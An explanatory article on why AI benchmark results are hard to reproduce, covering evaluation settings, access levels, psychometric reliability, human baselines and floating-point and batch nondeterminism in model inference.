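# Reproducing AI evaluations: model weights, internal inspection and restricted access

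## What must be held fixed to repeat an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Most evaluations of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, use a benchmark, which is a set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments and outside researchers use the scores to judge how capable or dangerous the model is. All three groups need to know whether someone else running the same test would get the same result.

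AI evaluations have a poor record of reproducibility so far, although they should seemingly be easier to repeat than most scientific experiments. A trained model is a fixed set of numbers, its weights, and a computer can run the same weights on the same question any number of times. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) describes an examination of 85 papers from two 2024 software engineering conferences. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI's models and supplied their materials. Only five of those were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Reproduction is difficult partly because a score depends on much more than the weights, and researchers often leave the rest unrecorded.

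### One question, from text to grade

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems like this one: a shop sells 12 boxes of pencils in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, so how many does it sell that day? In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran Qwen3 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba with about four billion weights, on 1,319 GSM8K questions. Their set-up is the example used from here on.

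The test software first puts the question into a template that marks where the user's text begins and ends. It may also add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The model processes the tokens using its architecture, which sets out the multiplications and additions to perform and their order, and its weights, which are numbers used in those calculations. Running a trained model this way is called inference. It produces one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

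A sampling rule turns the logits into a choice. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of choosing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This function is the softmax. Suppose only three tokens are in the running, with logits 4, 2 and 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 gives the first token 98 percent, and raising it to 2 leaves it with 63. The computer draws a token from these probabilities with a pseudo-random number generator, and the seed is the number that starts the generator. The same seed with the same probabilities gives the same draw.

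At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so inference software treats that setting as a special case and always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Nothing is drawn at random, so the seed should no longer matter. Outputs can still vary, because tiny rounding differences can change which token has the highest logit. Pape and colleagues used greedy decoding, one question at a time, on a single version of vLLM, a popular program for running models, and Qwen3 4B's score still varied by about 0.15 points over twelve runs. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of character-level reasoning, therefore goes too far in guaranteeing reproducible outputs at temperature zero for a given version of the software.

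The software appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. One different token early on can therefore change the rest of the answer. The last step is grading. For arithmetic, a short program can find the final number in the answer and compare it with 18. For essays and other open-ended tasks, the grader is often a second language model, so its version, prompt and settings are also part of the test.

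### The parts of the tested system

Any link in this chain can move the score. A rerun has to keep all of the following the same:

- The weights, meaning the exact files. A checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, identifies them. Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, produces different numbers, so Baltes and colleagues ask researchers to report its level and method.
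- The tokenizer and prompt template. Pape and colleagues found that Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, put an extra start token before the prompt even with its raw-input option switched on. Removing that one token raised the GSM8K score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B by 8.34 points.
- The architecture, as implemented in the code that comes with the weights.
- The numerical precision of the computation, which was 16-bit in the example.
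- The inference software and the hardware. For one small reasoning model, the gap between the best and worst software on GSM8K was 16.6 points.
- The decoding settings: temperature, seed, length limit and any penalties. Much of that 16.6-point gap came from a default in Ollama that penalizes repeated tokens.
- The system prompt and the wording of each question.
- The scaffold, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. The pencil question needs almost none.
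- The test items. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, reran one benchmark from its published recipe and got a different selection of examples, because the order of rows in the underlying data had changed.
- The grader, and the test software (the harness) that contains it. Batzner and colleagues cite the case of LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, which scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU depending on the harness.

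Of the things that must be held fixed, researchers most easily forget the software that runs the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that the field has conventions for reporting datasets, prompts, decoding settings and seeds, but none for inference software. In the book's experiments, changing only the attention routine within one program, which computes how tokens relate to one another, changed the generated text for 39 to 55 percent of prompts.

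### Why the weights do not fix the product

Downloaded weights stay the same as long as the file does, but the products most people use have other components that can affect their answers. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) list hidden system prompts, filters, web search, knowledge bases and customization from a user's past conversations. An outsider who sees a good answer cannot tell which component was responsible for it, which they call the credit assignment problem. For example, if a product passes 12 + 6 to a calculator, the correct total is little evidence of how well the model itself does arithmetic.

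An evaluation is even harder to repeat when it tests an agent, a model that works through a task in a loop, calling tools such as a web browser or a code runner and deciding what to do next. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the next prompt. A changed web page, a note in memory from an earlier session or a slow server that triggers a time limit will alter what the model computes from then on, even if its weights are the same.

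Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, treat an agent's score as the result of the model, scaffold, environment, stopping rule and grader together. They began with two reports that used different scaffolds and gave the same model scores about ten points apart on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. After an afternoon's reading, they still could not say which number to cite. They then graded eight agent benchmark papers on how fully each described its tests. The average was 0.38 out of 1, against 0.66 for four older benchmarks without agents. One person did the grading in a single pass, so those averages are rough. It takes less judgment to check whether a paper gives a digest, a fingerprint computed from the contents, for the container image that holds the test environment, and none of the eight did. Some gave a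 tag, but a tag is a label that its owner can move to different contents at any time.

A tester also cannot measure a scaffold's effect once and subtract it from later results, because the effect can vary between model versions. Batzner and colleagues compared two scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, using two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The same change of scaffold raised accuracy substantially for one version and lowered it for the other.

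### Exact repeats, statistical repeats and replications

People mean different things when they say that a result repeats. An exact repeat gives the same output, token for token or bit for bit. Pape and colleagues ran Qwen3 4B with twelve seeds on transformers, Hugging Face's reference software, and the model scored 90.83 percent (1,198 of 1,319 correct) every time. Equal scores don't prove an exact repeat, because two runs can miss different questions and still score the same, so someone has to compare the outputs themselves.

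A statistical repeat requires only that scores agree within the expected sampling error. If a tester samples at temperature 0.7, answers vary from run to run. When the draws for different questions are independent, the standard error of one run's score is at most √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. Here that limit is about 0.8 points for one run and about 1.1 points for the difference between two runs. Two runs one point apart would therefore count as a statistical repeat, but not two runs five points apart.

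The same statistical margin helps in judging changes of software. Qwen3 4B scored between 90.45 and 90.75 percent on five other programs. None of these scores matched the 90.83 exactly, but all are well within the margin. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 84.23 percent on the reference software to 74.30 percent on Ollama, a drop too large for sampling error to explain.

Testers should also keep the answers to individual questions, because average scores can match even when one run is faulty. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM, Stanford University's evaluation framework, and compared the results item by item with the official records. On one factual benchmark, about 92 percent of the scores matched, roughly what random sampling would produce. On a reasoning benchmark, one model's official outputs were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real text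 that scored a little above zero. Anyone looking only at the averages might have concluded that the model had answered poorly both times.

A replication tests the same claim with new items, a new implementation or a new team. For Qwen3 4B, another group might write 1,000 arithmetic problems and grade them with its own program. The score need not be 90.83, because the group is testing the broader claim that the model can solve grade-school arithmetic problems. If the model had memorized the GSM8K questions during training, an exact repeat would still produce the same answers, so it cannot support that claim by itself.

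### Open weights, closed models and levels of access

Who can repeat an evaluation depends on who has access to the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, its tokenizer and the code to run it. Michaelov and colleagues also require that the code let a user obtain the full set of probabilities the model computes for any input. The definition does not cover training data, which many developers of open-weight models keep private. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model through a service. The developer can change the model offered under the same name, or withdraw it.

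Evaluators may have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to a model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs, and even their choice of inputs may be limited. *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (2026) used temperature zero where possible, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did not accept sampling settings. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as logits or selected activations (the intermediate values a model computes between input and output). White-box access covers all of the weights, activations and gradients, which measure how a small change in any weight or activation would change the output. Most methods of inspecting a model's inner workings require white-box access.

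Researchers can have white-box access to a model without a copy of its weights. Michaelov and colleagues note that the US National Deep Inference Fabric already lets researchers examine the internal states of large open-weight models on machines they do not own. For closed models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors study sensitive material, including model internals, on a company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The auditors could run the same analyses as someone with a copy of the weights, but the company would control the machines, so the auditors would need a way to know which model was on them.

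### A record that a stranger could rerun

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST in early 2026, describes consistent practices for reproducible evaluation as only beginning to emerge. Batzner and colleagues gathered more than 200,000 published results and found that the service or platform that ran the model was unknown or missing in 98 percent of them. Many of those results came from tables in papers, so some of the missing details may be in the surrounding text, where a reader would have to search for them.

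Guidance on what to record has started to converge. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) was written by a group of governments that includes the United States, Japan and Kenya. It recommends that evaluators keep full logs, along with the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings. Pape and colleagues vary their list with how much the tester controls. For a hosted model, they recommend recording the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, every setting sent, and any system fingerprint the service returns.

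The record below is for the downloaded Qwen3 4B and uses Pape and colleagues' published settings. "Attach" marks the items a tester would copy from the run's files.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3 4B; attach download source, revision and checksum of each weight file |
| Precision | 16-bit floating point (FP16) |
| Tokenizer and template | The model's own, applied before the text reaches the inference software; attach version |
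| Inference software | transformers 4.57.0, Python 3.12, Ubuntu 22.04; attach container digest |
| Hardware | One NVIDIA H100 GPU, one question at a time |
| Decoding | Greedy; at most 2,048 output tokens; context window of 4,096; attach all other settings, defaults included |
| Seeds | Twelve; attach values |
| Prompts | Attach full text, including any system prompt, and whether the model's "thinking" mode was on |
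| Scaffold | No tools and no memory between questions |
| Test items | GSM8K, 1,319 questions; attach dataset version and checksum |
| Grader | Attach code and its version, with the rule for finding the final number |
| Result | 90.83 percent correct, identical across seeds |
| Logs | Attach run date and every prompt, output and grade |

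## Repeating a test on a model and on a person

A tester can write down everything needed to repeat Qwen3 4B's test of 1,319 arithmetic questions. A psychologist testing a person can record the questions, the room and the time allowed, but not the person's mental state, which taking the test changes a little. Specialists in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, have been working around this problem since the early twentieth century. Their methods help to show what access to a model's weights adds, and several of their warnings also apply to models.

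### True scores and error

Classical test theory, the standard account, splits any observed score x into a true score τ and an error ε:

x = τ + ε

The true score is the average a person would get over endless independent sittings under identical conditions. The error is whatever pushed one sitting above or below that average, such as a lucky guess or a bad night's sleep. Reliability, as Groh (2025) defines it in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, is a ratio of variances across a group of people:

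reliability = Var(τ) / Var(x)

At a reliability of 0.90, differences in true scores account for 90 percent of the variance in observed scores, and error accounts for the rest.

Nobody can observe a true score, so psychologists estimate reliability indirectly. For test-retest reliability, they give one group the same test twice and correlate the two sets of scores. For parallel-forms reliability, they use two versions of the test, with different questions that match in content and difficulty. When people mark the test, psychologists also check whether the markers agree. *Psychometrics for physicians*, a guide to medical examinations, calls harsh examiners "hawkish" and lenient ones "dovish", and a borderline student may pass or fail depending on which kind of examiner they get.

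Reliability also gives the typical size of the error in one person's score, the standard error of measurement:

SEM = σₓ √(1 − reliability)

Here σₓ is the standard deviation of observed scores, which is 15 on many intelligence tests. With a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of a score is 15 × √0.10, or about 4.7 points. Someone who scores 110 therefore has a 95 percent interval of roughly 101 to 119. Because each sitting has its own error, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so a five-point rise on a retest is little evidence that anything has changed.

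That 4.7 is an average over everyone who took the test. Some people's scores vary more than others', but as *Bias and precision in true‐score estimation* points out, a single score from one person gives no estimate of how much that person's scores would vary.

### The second sitting

A test-retest correlation equals the reliability only if true scores stay the same and the errors in the two sittings are unrelated. Groh works out what happens otherwise. If s is the correlation between true scores at the two sittings, e is the correlation between errors, and R is the reliability, the test-retest correlation is

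r = sR + e(1 − R)

If an excellent test (R = 0.90) measures a trait that shifts somewhat between sittings (s = 0.80) and the errors are unrelated, r is only 0.72, which is barely acceptable by the usual conventions. A poor test (R = 0.60) of a perfectly stable trait can reach an r of 0.90 if people carry over enough from the first sitting to raise e to 0.75. A psychologist cannot tell from the correlation alone which of these situations produced it.

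People change between sittings of a test. The Lothian Birth Cohorts are groups of Scots who took the same mental test at age 11 and again in old age. In the older cohort, according to *Effect sizes of APOE e4 on the same general cognitive ability test*, the average score of those who stayed in the study fell by 0.98 standard deviations between the ages of 79 and 90.

Testing people again sooner introduces practice effects. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, report average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake an identical form and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate one. On the scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, the gain on an identical form is about six points, more than the standard error of measurement. An alternate form that changes only surface details, such as names and numbers, often barely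 reduces the gain. Waiting doesn't help much either, because *Correction for retest effects across repeated measures of cognitive functioning* cites evidence that the gains can last for up to seven years, though they level off after three or four sittings.

*Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* lists three factors that may contribute to the gain: a real increase in ability, a drop in nerves or other distractions, and the learning of tricks specific to the test. Sommer and Arendasy favor the last explanation, because the gains do not seem to carry over to general ability.

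Long tests also tire people. For *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, 36 people answered questions for up to five hours. They were advised to take a break every 60 to 90 minutes, so anyone who didn't was tested under somewhat different conditions.

### What a saved model allows

Psychometricians know that their theory's endless series of independent test sittings is imaginary. *Rejoinder*, a contribution to a debate about reliability, calls this a thought model that nobody can examine experimentally with people, because memory and practice affect later sittings.

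A tester can come close to running that experiment on a model. Each run starts from the same weights and an empty conversation, so earlier attempts don't affect it. The tester can run a thousand copies side by side, or change one word of a question and test both versions from the same starting state. The model's files also don't change in storage, so if someone still has software that can run them in ten years, they can test the same model again.

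*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem had four versions, with or without an irrelevant passage and with or without a request to explain the answer. Every model attempted all 240 versions five times, each time in a separate request that carried nothing over from earlier ones. The irrelevant passage cut the share of correct answers by 12.3 percentage points. This design would not work with people, because a student would already know the problem by the second version. A study of people would have to give different versions to different students and allow for differences between the groups.

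Akimitsu reached the models through an online service, so a reset does not require the weights, although retesting the same models years later does. The answers still varied after a reset, and even at temperature zero the models changed their final answer in about two of every three sets of five runs.

Small changes in wording can have much larger effects. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) cites a test of whether GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, could follow a character's false belief about where an object was. Accuracy fell from 97.5 percent to zero when the story put the object on a box instead of in it. Psychologists design parallel forms, which are different versions of the same test, to catch such dependence on wording, and they can try hundreds of forms on a model in an afternoon.

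The reliability ratio does not apply to a single model, which has one true score and so no variance in true scores. Repeated runs still measure the error for that particular model, whereas a psychologist testing one person has to use a group average. The measured error depends on the settings, and Lin notes in a review, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), that the settings that make a model look most reliable, such as greedy decoding, may be the least like those of ordinary use.

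### Repeating experiments in psychology

A replication project called SCORE gives some idea of what psychologists lose because they cannot reset a person before repeating a test. It involved 865 researchers, according to the New York Times (2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the project's attempts to replicate 274 positive findings from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The teams used the original materials where they could, had their plans reviewed in advance, and gathered enough data to give the median replication a 99.6 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

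Fifty-eight of the papers were in psychology. By the project's count, 28.4 of them, or 49 percent, gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. The count is fractional because some papers had several claims, each counted in part. The median correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.11, so the share of variance explained, which is the square of the correlation, fell from about 8 percent to about 1 percent.

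Changes in people don't account for all of this. The project chose only positive findings, which tend to shrink when repeated because luck helped some of them reach significance. Small samples and selective reporting probably contributed too. Across all fields, the success rate also ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent depending on which of thirteen definitions of success was used. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) checked how such methods of judging success perform on data like SCORE's. They concluded that one original study and one replication often hold too little information to show whether a finding replicated.

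Psychologists cannot go back to the original participants, as they were, and run the original experiment again. Tyner and colleagues say that, strictly speaking, there is no such thing as an exact replication. For example, a 2009 study used President Obama as a stimulus, and a team repeating it today has to decide whether to use Obama, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. With a saved model, a team could run the original experiment before changing anything. If they got the original result, they would know to look for the cause of any later failure in whatever they had changed.

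### A thousand runs of one subject

Copies of a model share the same weights and training, but they are so easy to make that researchers are tempted to count them as separate participants. Lin's review gives the example of a study that collects 1,000 answers from one model at temperature 1 and analyzes them as if 1,000 people had replied. The resulting confidence intervals are far too narrow, because the answers all come from one model, even though they may be independent draws from its range of possible answers.

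The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher tests m models k times each, that true scores differ between models with standard deviation B, and that one model's runs vary with standard deviation W. The standard error of the overall average, as an estimate for models in general, is

√(B²/m + W²/(mk))

If B is 10 points and W is 5, a thousand runs of one model estimate that model's own average to within about 0.16 points, but the error for models in general is still 10. Splitting the thousand runs evenly among 20 models reduces that error to about 2.2. This figure is optimistic because the formula treats the models as independent. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) argues that they are not, and that characters simulated on one model are not independent either. Telling each copy of a model to play a different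 person therefore does not make the copies a sample of people.

Averaging many people's guesses often gives a good estimate because their independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Lin's review cites an attempt by Aher and colleagues to reproduce this "wisdom of crowds" using copies of a model as simulated participants. The attempt failed because the copies did not make independent mistakes.

None of this is a problem if the claim is about one model. A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know about that model, and a thousand runs give it a thousand useful measurements. Those runs don't reduce the error that comes from having a limited set of test items.

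### Practice, memory and the meaning of a score

Resetting a model clears the conversation but doesn't change the weights. If the test questions were in the training data, the model has in effect practiced them, and every copy starts with the same advantage. Leaked questions cause a similar problem in human testing. Sommer and Arendasy report that questions passed on to later candidates become easier and worse at separating strong candidates from weak ones, and that scores may come to depend more on long-term memory.

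With models, test questions usually leak from one generation to the next. Researchers publish a benchmark, people discuss it online, and developers train the next model on text that includes the questions and sometimes the answers. A psychologist knows how many times a volunteer has sat the test, but someone who downloads a model without its training data usually does not know whether that data included the questions. Rewording the questions can help a tester find out, because a model that does well on the published wording and badly on an equivalent one is probably recalling the answer. Akimitsu withheld the 60 economics problems from publication to keep them out of training data. If a model's weights have been saved, a tester can also give it questions written after its training ended, which cannot have been in the training data.

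An agent that keeps notes between sessions can, like a person, draw on its first attempt at a test when it takes the test again. Testers who run the agent themselves can prevent this by saving its memory files along with the weights and restoring both before each run. Users of a consumer product often cannot do that. Lin advises researchers to test through a developer's programming interface instead of its website, where saved memories and custom instructions can contaminate a retest. Even without lasting memory, each answer in a long conversation becomes part of the prompt for the next, so Lin recommends a new session for each run through the full set of questions.

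Repeatability is also a small part of what makes a human test good. Before psychologists trust a score, they look for evidence of validity, meaning evidence that the score supports their interpretation of it. They ask whether the questions cover the subject, whether people reach their answers in the way the test assumes, whether related questions give related answers, and whether scores predict anything outside the test. Lin's review argues that this work does not transfer to a new kind of test-taker, and that studies of models often skip it. Some models agree both that they are introverts and that they are extroverts. Even if a model gave the same answers on every run, they would still be weak evidence about its extraversion.

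In the same review, Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, outscored both people and GPT-4 on a test of spotting social blunders, although it did badly on most related tests. The questions asked whether a character had known something, and the model nearly always answered that the character had not, which happened to be correct. When the researchers added stories in which the character did know, the model gave the same answer. Rerunning the original test would not have exposed this. A tester with the weights might also have looked at how the model reached its answers, a check that isn't available when testing people.

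The lack of validity research matters most for traits such as honesty or caution. In arithmetic, by contrast, an answer is correct however the model arrived at it, and the only uncertainty is how the model would do on other sums.

### The human half of a comparison

Many evaluations report a human score next to the model's, and developers use the comparison to claim that a model has reached human level. Anyone with the weights can rerun the test on the model, but the human score depends on who took part and under what conditions, and benchmark papers often omit both.

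Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, examined 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two gave no human baseline. Another 28 percent gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one report stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

The team then measured how much such details matter. They chose 960 questions from ten benchmarks and cut each down to two possible answers. They varied whether people saw the image for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and whether they read the question before or after the image. 153 people completed 35,136 trials, including some in a follow-up that restored the original answer options.

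People who glimpsed the image and then read the question were right 66.9 percent of the time, compared with 81.0 percent for those who read the question first and had no time limit. On one benchmark, the gap between the best and worst conditions was 24 points. With no change to the models, 13 of the 20 tested beat the people who had only a glimpse, and six beat those who had unlimited time.

Three of the ten benchmarks had a published human score to compare:

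| Benchmark | Published human score (%) | Kang and colleagues' best condition (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5 | 87.5 |
| MMVP | 95.7 | 82.5 |
| V* | 98.95 | 60.6 |

The comparison is rough because the published scores cover the full benchmarks in their original formats, while Kang and colleagues used 96 questions from each. The format cannot explain the gap on V*, since having only two options should have made the questions easier. V* questions are about small details in large images, and the participants could not zoom in. The published reports do not give enough detail to tell whether the original volunteers could.

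The human score also depends on who takes the test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, given the same instructions and tools as the model. *AwarenessBench* used equal numbers of high-school students, doctoral students and IT engineers. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can build AI agents, had two people attempt each task and let them use Anthropic's coding assistant with Claude Opus 4.8. Its human score is therefore the score of a person with one particular assistant. Repeating the measurement in a few years would require similar people and a model that Anthropic may no longer offer.

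Some benchmarks recruit no human participants. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, takes nearly all its human results from published studies, even though its versions of the tasks differ. For example, its images for a visual memory task are probably easier than the photographs in the source study. People would likely score higher with these images than they did in that study, so comparing the agents with the published result makes them look better than they should.

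Even a well-run baseline doesn't establish whether the test measures the same thing in people and models. Lin's workflow requires statistical evidence that the items work alike for both groups before researchers interpret a difference in average scores as a difference in the underlying trait. This requirement is reasonable for a personality scale but probably excessive for a claim that a model answered more questions correctly.

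Better reporting would fix part of the problem. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. Kang and colleagues plan to go further by releasing every individual response with its viewing condition and reaction time. Other researchers will be able to recheck the analysis and compare new models with the same answers, but if they change the questions or the time limit, they will have to recruit new people.

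## Why identical weights can give different answers, and how to prevent it

A model may give different answers when a test is rerun, even at temperature zero with the same weights, prompt and software. This happens because computers add numbers with limited precision. The order of the additions affects the rounding, and that order can depend on how busy the machine is. Engineers now understand the problem well enough to prevent it, and doing so slows the model much less than it did in 2025.

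### A sum that depends on its order

Suppose a calculator keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004, rounds that to 1,000, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

Computers do the same thing in binary. They store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the size. Developers usually run language models in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps so few digits that it has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first brings the total to 1.0043, which BF16 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves the total at 1,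 because each is too small to change it. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 16 more binary digits, both orders give the same result for this sum, but order still changes the last digit of some others.

Every matrix multiplication in a model consists of many long sums, so there are many places where the order of addition can change the result. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab gives an extreme example in a 2025 article, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. It took eight numbers whose exact total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different results.

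### Why a busy server changes the order

The usual explanation for the changing order is that parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab argues that this misses the main cause. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most models, has many cores. If each core adds its share to a common total as soon as it is ready, the order depends on which core finishes first. Programmers call this an atomic addition. The hardware guarantees that every share enters the total, but not in what order. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their paper before disputing it.

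In the company's first test, multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave results that matched bit for bit, even though the GPU rounds numbers and its cores work in parallel. Running a language model rarely involves atomic additions, whose order can vary between runs, because programmers have found ways to divide up a sum and add the parts in a fixed order with almost no loss of speed. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore produce identical outputs.

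People who use a server don't control which other requests are processed with theirs. To get more work out of each GPU, the server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how many requests are waiting. The routines that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. A large batch has enough separate sums to occupy every core, so each core can do a whole sum by itself. In a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the kernel cuts each sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and combines the partial totals at the end. This groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding.

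A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's result does not depend on how many other requests share the batch. Standard kernels for matrix multiplication lack this property, and Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero. The problem also affects servers that use CPUs or Google's TPUs instead of GPUs, because they batch requests too.

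Batching also has less obvious effects. Inference software may process a long prompt in one pass or in pieces, and may reuse stored results from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that the software groups some sums differently when a model reads 100 tokens and then generates 50 than when it reads all 150 as a prompt.

### From a rounding error to a different text

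Different rounding shifts the logits slightly. Under greedy decoding, this doesn't change which token is chosen unless the top two are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case where two runs of the same model chose different tokens. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65 percent to 46.64 percent, so the model continued from a different text in each run.

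Near-ties between the two most likely tokens are rare, but a long answer has many positions where one can occur. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured the gap between the two highest logits at 2.6 million positions in the outputs of three small models. At about 1 percent of positions the gap was under 0.1, so the leading token was at most about 10 percent more likely than the runner-up. Running a model in BF16 on a different type of GPU changed the gap by a median of 0.063, which is enough to reverse some of these near-ties.

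If each token has a probability p of flipping, the chance that an answer of L tokens contains at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^L

The measurements imply that p, the chance of divergence at each token, is roughly 0.003. At that rate, about 59 percent of 300-token answers and about 95 percent of 1,000-token answers would diverge. Reasoning models are the most likely to diverge because they write long chains of working before they answer. The formula is an approximation because it treats tokens as independent, but when Cooper and colleagues compared predictions of this kind with the divergence they measured, the median ratio was 1.5.

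Once two answers to the same request diverge, they rarely match again. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, then repeated them on a server receiving six requests a second. The two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but most matched almost nowhere after the first difference.

Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation on a much larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3 with 235 billion weights. It asked the model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the company repeated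 the experiment with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same. This is strong evidence for its explanation, although it comes from a single prompt.

Both birthplaces are correct, so a grader would accept either. Sometimes the final answer changes as well. Xin and colleagues found that varying only the load on SGLang, another widely used inference program, changed the model's answer to 33 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions.

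Sampling at a higher temperature does not avoid the problem. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran test questions in batches with other, randomly chosen questions, on four models and on chips from both NVIDIA and Huawei, and compared the probabilities of individual tokens. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably from run to run, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed, and the pattern was similar for every model and chip. So even with the same seed, the same random draw may select a different token because the probabilities are slightly different.

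### How far a score can move

Yuan and colleagues deliberately varied the hardware to measure the effect on benchmark scores. They ran four models of seven or eight billion weights with greedy decoding in twelve configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated each configuration in BF16, in FP32 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more binary digits of precision than BF16. The tests included AIME'24, which has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and MATH500, which has 500 problems. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's score across the twelve configurations, in percentage points.

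| Model | AIME'24: BF16 | AIME'24: FP16 | AIME'24: FP32 | MATH500: BF16 | MATH500: FP16 | MATH500: FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (non-reasoning) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (non-reasoning) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

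A standard deviation of 9.15 points is alarming for a procedure that many researchers assume is deterministic. Each score is a whole number of problems, so a standard deviation that large across twelve scores means the best and worst configurations were at least six problems, or 20 points, apart. Someone who ran the test once on each of two machines could easily have mistaken the difference for an improvement in the model.

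But AIME'24 is a very short test. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the standard deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, where each problem is worth 0.2 points, the same model's score had a standard deviation of about one point. The short test also makes comparisons between formats unreliable. One of the reasoning models was less stable on AIME'24 in FP16 than in BF16, even though FP16 is more precise.

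The texts varied far more than the MATH500 scores. In BF16, the Qwen-based reasoning model gave different outputs in different configurations on over 90 percent of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. The length of its answers to the same AIME'24 problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning has become shorter.

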